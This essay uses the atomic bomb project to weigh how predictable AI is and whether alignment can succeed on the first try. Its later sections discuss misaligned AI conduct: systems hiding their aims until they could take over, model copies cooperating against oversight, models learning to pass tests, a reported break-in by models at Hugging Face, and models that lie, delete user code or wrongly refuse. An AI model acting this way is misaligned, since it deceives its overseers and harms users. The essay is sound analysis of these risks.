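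Suppose someone had predicted on every New Year's Day from 1903 to 1942 that nobody would achieve a controlled release of atomic energy in the next five years. Thirty-five of the forty predictions would have been right, but the five wrong ones would have been the last five, when a warning would have been useful. High overall accuracy is therefore little reassurance to someone who needs to know when to prepare.

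A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares forecasting a breakthrough to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always another twenty rolls, even just before the 1. Likewise, if a breakthrough has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, a perfect forecaster will say "twenty years" every year until it arrives. The breakthrough will follow within three years of such a forecast about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³), without the forecaster having made any mistake. But a 14 per cent chance within three years may well justify preparing now, which was Rabi's point to Fermi.

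### A jump in explosive power

Someone who studied only the history of explosives would have forecast the bomb even less well than the physicists did, because no extrapolation of earlier progress would have predicted such a large jump in effectiveness. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT for its weight. The best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times as effective by 1960.

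Grace thinks that expecting a similar leap in AI confuses two kinds of sudden change. Yudkowsky's comparisons of AI with nuclear technology concern a single pile of uranium, which does little until k passes 1 and then reacts very quickly. An AI system that became good enough to improve itself might speed up in the same way. The power of explosives jumped for a different reason. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and no kind of reaction falls in between. Grace sees no obvious equivalent gap in AI.

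She considers whether critical mass might connect the two, since it rules out very small, weak nuclear bombs, but the timing doesn't fit. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion, so even if bombs had grown gradually over that period, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

Her argument removes a reason to expect a jump in AI, but it doesn't show that there won't be one. Overall AI performance has mostly followed steady trends so far, which fits her view. However, the power of explosives also followed a steady trend until 1940, and a forecaster would have needed to know about fission to expect the jump. AI forecasters have good data on trends but no theory they could use to tell whether there is something comparable to discover.

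### How recent AI forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts about AI, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its spring survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. The institute sets a high bar for AGI, requiring it to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

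The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems that take over AI research in 2027 and quickly surpass people. When the group graded its early predictions, it found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and it later put the figure nearer 75. At those rates, developments that the scenario expected in a year take about sixteen to eighteen months. This is a small error compared with the MAUD committee's cost estimates, which were too low by a factor of forty or more. But the group graded its own predictions, and it has yet to test the scenario's boldest claim, that AI research will speed up sharply once AI does most of it.

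On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028 as of July 2026, later than it had been in August 2025. The question uses a fixed list of tests, so it sets a far lower bar than the institute's definition of AGI. Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from forecasters predicting different things.

Taken together, these results do not show that the experts are about right. The institute's experts misjudged scores on benchmarks, which Barak considers the most predictable part of AI. In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* he objects to using opinion polls of scientists in place of the principled analysis that physicists could do for fission, and calls some of the resulting percentages "cargo cult science". That is harsh, since a poll can at least show how much experts disagree. But nobody can correct a panel's median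 the way physicists could correct Frisch and Peierls's number. Frisch and Peierls wrote down their assumptions, which let James Chadwick see which one was wrong and have it measured.

### Before or after the key discovery

The bomb became predictable in stages. Before December 1938 nobody could have given a sensible date, because nobody knew that uranium could split. After the neutron experiments of March 1939, physicists could calculate whether a bomb was possible, and within about two and a half years they were nearly certain that it was. They still couldn't predict when one would be built. Badash and colleagues write that in 1939 nuclear physicists thought any weapon would be a task for the next generation. The timetable became predictable only after the American government decided to pay for the work.

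If today's methods need only more computation and engineering to produce AGI, AI is roughly where the bomb was in 1942, and forecasts based on trends and budgets deserve some trust. If the methods lack an essential idea, AI may be closer to where the bomb was in December 1938, when Szilard gave up on a chain reaction. The idea could arrive next month or in thirty years, and today's trends would be little help in predicting when.

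Physicists in early 1939 agreed that they needed to measure how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and Szilard and Zinn found evidence of these neutrons in an afternoon. No experiment could settle the equivalent question about AGI so quickly, because researchers disagree about whether anything is missing and, if so, what.

AI developers may already have everything they need to keep making systems more capable, but may not yet have made the discovery that would let them predict or guarantee alignment. The date of a dangerous system would then be much easier to forecast than the date of a safe one.

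## Whether lessons from the bomb carry over to AI

People draw opposite lessons from the bomb's first-time success, but their arguments have the same form:

1. The atomic bomb was a new and dangerous technology.
2. It worked the first time because its makers had some advantage, X.
3. AI developers have X as well. (Pessimists say that they lack it.)
4. AI will therefore probably work the first time it has to. (Pessimists conclude that it will probably fail.)

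The optimist needs the advantage in question to be enough for success, or nearly enough. The pessimist needs it to be indispensable, because lacking one advantage matters little if there are other ways to succeed. A single success shows only that everything the project had, including its luck, was enough that time, so it can't show that any one advantage was indispensable. Counting the uranium and plutonium bombs as two successes adds little evidence. Even if such projects worked first time in only 22 per cent of cases, two of them would both work about one time in twenty.

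Premise 1 is true, but the word "worked" in premise 2 is misleading. A bomb works if it explodes, and a dud at Trinity would have hurt nobody. People most fear an AI that works extremely well but pursues the wrong aims. The explosion at Trinity is therefore a precedent for AI capability, while the nearest precedent for alignment is the physicists' correct conclusion that the explosion would not ignite the air.

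Premise 2 is hard to establish because the project had several advantages at once.

| Possible X | The bomb project | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tested theory | Explained the chain reaction, but put Trinity's yield about six times too low | Can forecast loss accurately, but not alignment |
| Tests of parts | Covered almost everything except the nuclear explosion | Can test monitors and access controls, but can't divide a trained network into parts with known jobs |
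| Wide margins | Needed only a quarter of the yield it forecast for Trinity | Don't know what to hold in reserve |
| Several approaches at once | Needed only one of them to work | May need every developer to avoid disaster |
| Luck | Delayed neutrons made reactors controllable | Can't plan on it |

Nobody can rerun the project without one of these advantages to see whether it would still have succeeded. Most of the debate is instead about premise 3 and how the two technologies differ.

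### A theory of fission, but none of intelligence

Joseph Martin and Marta Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the hard scientific work behind the bomb was over before the project began. The project could draw on about fifty years of atomic and nuclear physics, and its remaining problems were mostly in engineering. By contrast, they write, nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, in animals or machines. They conclude that a crash programme to develop AI would be a much riskier investment.

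The claim that the project needed very little new nuclear physics is overstated, since a measurement at Los Alamos forced the project to abandon the plutonium gun design. But the physicists already knew which numbers they needed, while AI researchers who want to predict alignment cannot list what they would have to measure.

Martin and Halina's 2019 conclusion about investment now looks wrong, because AI companies have since made their systems far more capable without finding a theory of intelligence. A theory may still be indispensable for alignment, if developers eventually reach a point where they can't learn from a failure and try again.

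Soares argued in 2023 that AI used to be a science, because researchers were trying to work out how minds function. They failed, and most of their successors build and train networks without trying to understand them. He said that if researchers really understood networks, they could write small programs by hand that did things only trained networks could do before, and could identify a network's strange failures before anyone ran into them. Several teams with these abilities would have competing theories of how networks change as they grow.

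One reader replied that this was like saying aerodynamics stopped being a science once people started building planes. The reader has a fair point that researchers can learn more from systems that work than from systems that don't. But aircraft designers can usually explain why a wing produces lift, and Soares complains that AI developers can't give that kind of explanation. He also expects a better theory to make AI more capable before it makes AI safer, because researchers would notice a network's inefficiencies sooner than its misdirected aims.

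### A clear goal

The bomb's makers also had an unusually clear goal. Everyone at Trinity knew the test had succeeded, but researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI. Martin and Halina compare this problem to the study of animal minds, where scientists still argue about what counts as a fair test of intelligence.

They concede that narrow AI systems often have a clear goal, such as beating the best human player at a game. A developer could therefore propose picking measurable goals and pursuing them one at a time. This approach works for capability up to a point, though METR's three incompatible estimates for one model show that even capability can be hard to measure. It works less well for alignment, because a system may meet the measurable goal in a way its developers would have forbidden.

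The bomb project's goal was clear partly because it left out much of what would happen after the explosion. Martin and Halina point out that the project looks like a straightforward success only if success means building a device that explodes. The Franck Report, written by a group of physicists in Chicago before the bombing of Hiroshima, urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and predicted an arms race. The government used it anyway, and the arms race followed. If those consequences count, it is much less obvious that the bomb worked the first time.

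### Designed bombs and trained networks

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers specified every part of the bomb, but nobody chooses the individual weights of a neural network. In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barak (2025), who works on alignment at OpenAI, argues that this distinction is too sharp. He compares AI models to Microsoft Windows, which has tens of millions of lines of code and has evolved over decades. Nobody fully understands Windows, and people still find serious security flaws in it, but its makers can shape it and its users can rely on it. He also thinks developers control their models much better than parents control their children.

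The comparison with Windows shows that people can usefully control something they only partly understand, but it is less reassuring about rare disasters. A programmer can usually find and correct the code that causes a flaw in Windows, but an unwanted aim in a neural network has no known line of code to correct. Microsoft has also been able, over decades, to repair flaws in Windows after they caused damage.

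### One military project and many companies

Other critics object to the comparison because AI is a commercial technology with many uses. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. It adds that a country can run a nuclear power station without making bomb-grade material, but an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

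In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a few governments could control. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have evaded export controls on them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

These critics are mainly concerned with how to stop a technology from spreading, but their points also matter for prediction. The bomb's designers had to predict one event, whereas the developer of a general-purpose system has to predict how it will behave in uses that nobody has thought of yet. The number of developers matters too. If three independent projects each have an 80 per cent chance of success, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, but only a 51 per cent chance that all three will. The bomb programme needed only one of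 its parallel approaches to work, but if one misaligned system could harm everyone, every AI project would have to succeed.

Commercial use also has an advantage, because millions of customers find faults that a secret laboratory would miss. Martin and Halina think the electrical grid is a better comparison than the bomb. The grid began in the private sector, grew piecemeal and gradually became part of existing systems. Governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. If AI develops this way, society might adjust to it step by step, without facing a single decisive test.

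One supposed difference between the bomb and AI, their cost, has disappeared. Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project came near the bomb's cost of $2 billion, or about $30 billion at the prices when they wrote. Several technology companies now spend more than that on data centres in a year.

### Before and After

Plutonium has no goals, so its behaviour at Trinity could not depend on what it would gain. An AI system that pursues goals may behave differently once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares base their main argument on this difference in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an essay on their book's website.

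They write that developers must align a system Before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and that the alignment must still hold After. Developers can test a system safely only Before, while it has no realistic chance of taking over, because a failed test After would leave nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. One could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his position. But the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

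They consider several ways around the problem:

- Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it could seize power, and train it not to. They would then have trained only a system that was easy to fool. Being told about a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail.
- Researchers could read a system's internal states and calculate what it would do if it had the opportunity. They would be relying on a theory of cognition that nobody had tested under the conditions that matter.
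- Several superintelligent systems could police one another. That arrangement would also have to work the first time.

Even an excellent theory might fail. Newtonian mechanics made accurate predictions in thousands of cases, but it breaks down near the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. In this scenario, a regulator would have to refuse permission to scientists who had extensive evidence for their theory but couldn't explain Mercury's orbit.

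However, new conditions don't always break a theory. No experiment before Trinity had reproduced the heat and pressure of a nuclear explosion, yet the chain reaction ran much as the physicists expected. One of Barak's readers similarly objects that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that an AI gaining power is the kind of change that does break a theory. Their reason is plausible. Unlike a machine shipped to Australia, an AI with hidden aims has an incentive to behave differently once it gains power, because it benefits from betraying its developers only when it could succeed.

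Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the whole case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In a passage quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they object that the book is closer to an extended metaphor than to an argument, with no clear premises and no theory that data could disprove. They wrote this for their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute.

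The complaint about metaphors is partly fair, but the argument about Before and After can be stated without Bob or Newton. It is hard to test because the decisive observation would come too late. That difficulty comes from the situation the argument describes, but it doesn't make the argument true. A review on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven because it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

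### Whether developers will get many chances

Barak's main reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a gradual process as if it had a single threshold. He argues that AI systems improve continuously and that different skills pass the human level at different times. As companies give these systems longer and more important tasks, any tendency to pursue hidden aims should cause visible harm long before it could cause extinction. He also points out that the book describes reactor and spacecraft accidents but never mentions the many reactors and spacecraft that worked.

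Barak extends the story of Bob by arguing that in reality there would be many versions of him, starting as interns and rising to manage teams, then perhaps towns and provinces. The feared outcome would require all of them to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else, which he finds very unlikely. He thinks current alignment methods will not be good enough for much more powerful systems, and he doesn't claim that AI is safe by default. But he expects that if people fail, they will have missed many chances to succeed.

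Horowitz and Kahn's third objection to the nuclear comparison is that owning even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

Yudkowsky replied to Barak in the comments that the gap is between failures people can observe and a failure that kills the observer. Even if progress is perfectly continuous, he argued, lessons from the first kind of failure still have to hold for the second.

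Another reader stated the problem more precisely. Suppose that systems above some level of capability, A, can reliably hide their aims, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, B. Researchers can then study scheming only in systems below A, which are bad at hiding their aims and so may differ from the systems that matter. Between A and B, developers would see no serious misbehaviour, however gradually capability rose. If the rise took two years, they might take those two years as proof that their methods worked.

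Barak answers that there will be many systems, made by rival companies, and that some would give themselves away. If each of 100 copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. But copies of one model have the same weights, so a disguise that works for one may work for all of them. Systems from different companies provide a better safeguard, unless they learn to cooperate.

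The break-in at Hugging Face fits Barak's expectation, because the models did real harm long before anyone thought they could take over the world. But Barak also wrote that humanity is "still perfectly capable of blowing all its shots". OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after a warning, which supports a worry among Barak's readers that companies will patch each failure without fixing its cause.

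The number of useful chances also depends on how fast AI improves. Barak doubts that a system could improve itself in a sudden burst. He suggests that, in an optimistic case, one model might take eight months to train, the next four months, and the one after that two months. If training times kept halving, the whole series would finish within sixteen months, however many models it included. That is gradual compared with a sudden burst, but very fast for a regulator.

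The philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, writes in a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he expects three to five years' progress in a single year once AI fully automates AI research. If finding and fixing a serious fault took six months, AI would advance in that time as much as it now does in eighteen to thirty months.

Barak asked what evidence from current systems would change his opponents' minds. One reader wanted current models to almost never lie, delete a user's code or wrongly refuse a request, at least on tasks within their ability, before companies build stronger ones. Another warned that developers who simply push the measured failure rate towards zero may mistake a lower rate for progress. Both are right, because frequent failures show that current methods are inadequate, but the rate may fall only because models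 have learned to pass the tests.

Gradual deployment is therefore a good way to find faults that appear whether or not a system has much power, such as carelessness and casual dishonesty. It is least reliable for finding an aim that a system acts on only when it expects to succeed.

### A ball, a ramp and one attempt

In *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell describe an exercise they ran to find out whether people can get something right the first time when they can test only part of it. A metal ball rolls down a toy-car track and flies off the edge of a table. Participants have about an hour to decide where on the floor to put a cup so that the ball lands in it. They may measure anything and run partial tests, but they get only one complete run.

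Most people treat it as a textbook problem, calculating the ball's speed from the height of the ramp and then how far it will travel as it falls. In the post's example, this gives a speed of 3.4 metres a second and a distance of 0.8 metres. But this calculation leaves out the ball's spin. A solid ball that rolls without slipping puts two-sevenths of its energy into spinning, so it moves about 15 per cent slower and lands about 12 centimetres short of the predicted spot. One reader confidently argued that the spin was too small to matter.

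The participant in the example corrected for spin but still missed the cup. Unlike a textbook ramp, the track bends under the ball. A reader suggested that the ball may also slide down the steep part at the top instead of rolling.

A more successful participant also noticed the bending, but didn't try to calculate its effect. He filmed the ball rolling down the ramp and used the video to work out its speed at the bottom. He had already filmed a falling ball to check that it obeyed the textbook equations. On his one attempt, the ball hit the back of the cup and knocked it over, which counted as a success.

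Wentworth puts the overall success rate at about 5 to 15 per cent, and says that half of those who succeeded were lucky. One of them was off by a factor of two in the arithmetic, which happened to suit that day's ramp. About half of the roughly four attempts that measured the speed from video succeeded. One group that failed had averaged its measured and calculated speeds as a compromise between two members. Wentworth concludes that getting a technical task right first time is a rare but real skill, and that people who have only seen others fail wrongly decide that nobody can do it.

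This is weak evidence for a general skill. If two of four attempts succeeded, the method's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. The rules also discouraged tests of more than about half the run, and several readers thought this ruled out rolling the ball to the bottom of the ramp. One reviewer said the solution felt like cheating. He had once asked Wentworth whether the task was possible without that trick, and Wentworth said it seemed much harder. Another reader compared the trick to letting an AI system become superintelligent and cutting the power just before it starts killing people.

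Still, the exercise weakens the pessimist's claim that a full theory is indispensable. The man with the video did not understand the ramp and did not need to, but he did need to know that only the ball's speed at the edge mattered, which he learned from mechanics. The ball also landed in the same place every time and rolled the same way whether or not the cup was there, and an AI developer may have neither advantage.

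### What a loose analogy can do

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that an analogy can be useful even between very different things. She reviewed 43 works in which researchers use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. The works cover the early years of the technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. The researchers readily admit that AI differs from nuclear technology, for example because it is software and private companies lead its development.

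Hatz found that these writers use the analogy for purposes that don't require the bomb and AI to be closely similar. They borrow terms from it, as when strategists adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction to describe rival states that could sabotage each other's AI projects. They also draw warnings from it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and a similar plan for AI might fail for the same reason. Finally, the analogy makes radical proposals for control easier to discuss.

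Hatz included only works that make recommendations about governance or reducing risk, so her finding does not directly cover claims about predictability. Some of those claims pass her test anyway. The ratio of margin to uncertainty is a useful idea for AI developers even though they do not work with plutonium. The failure of the plutonium gun is a useful warning that a test sample may differ from the final product, and the warning applies wherever the same mistake is possible. One example is enough to show that first-time success can happen.

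Using the bomb to estimate how likely AI is to succeed requires much more similarity, because the estimate depends on the two projects having the same causes of success. Hatz can treat differences between them as lessons, but those differences count directly against such an estimate. She also repeats two cautions from the works she reviewed: we can't see what would have happened otherwise, and there has been only one nuclear revolution. A treaty designer can still adapt an idea from one case, but a single case gives little basis for estimating a probability.
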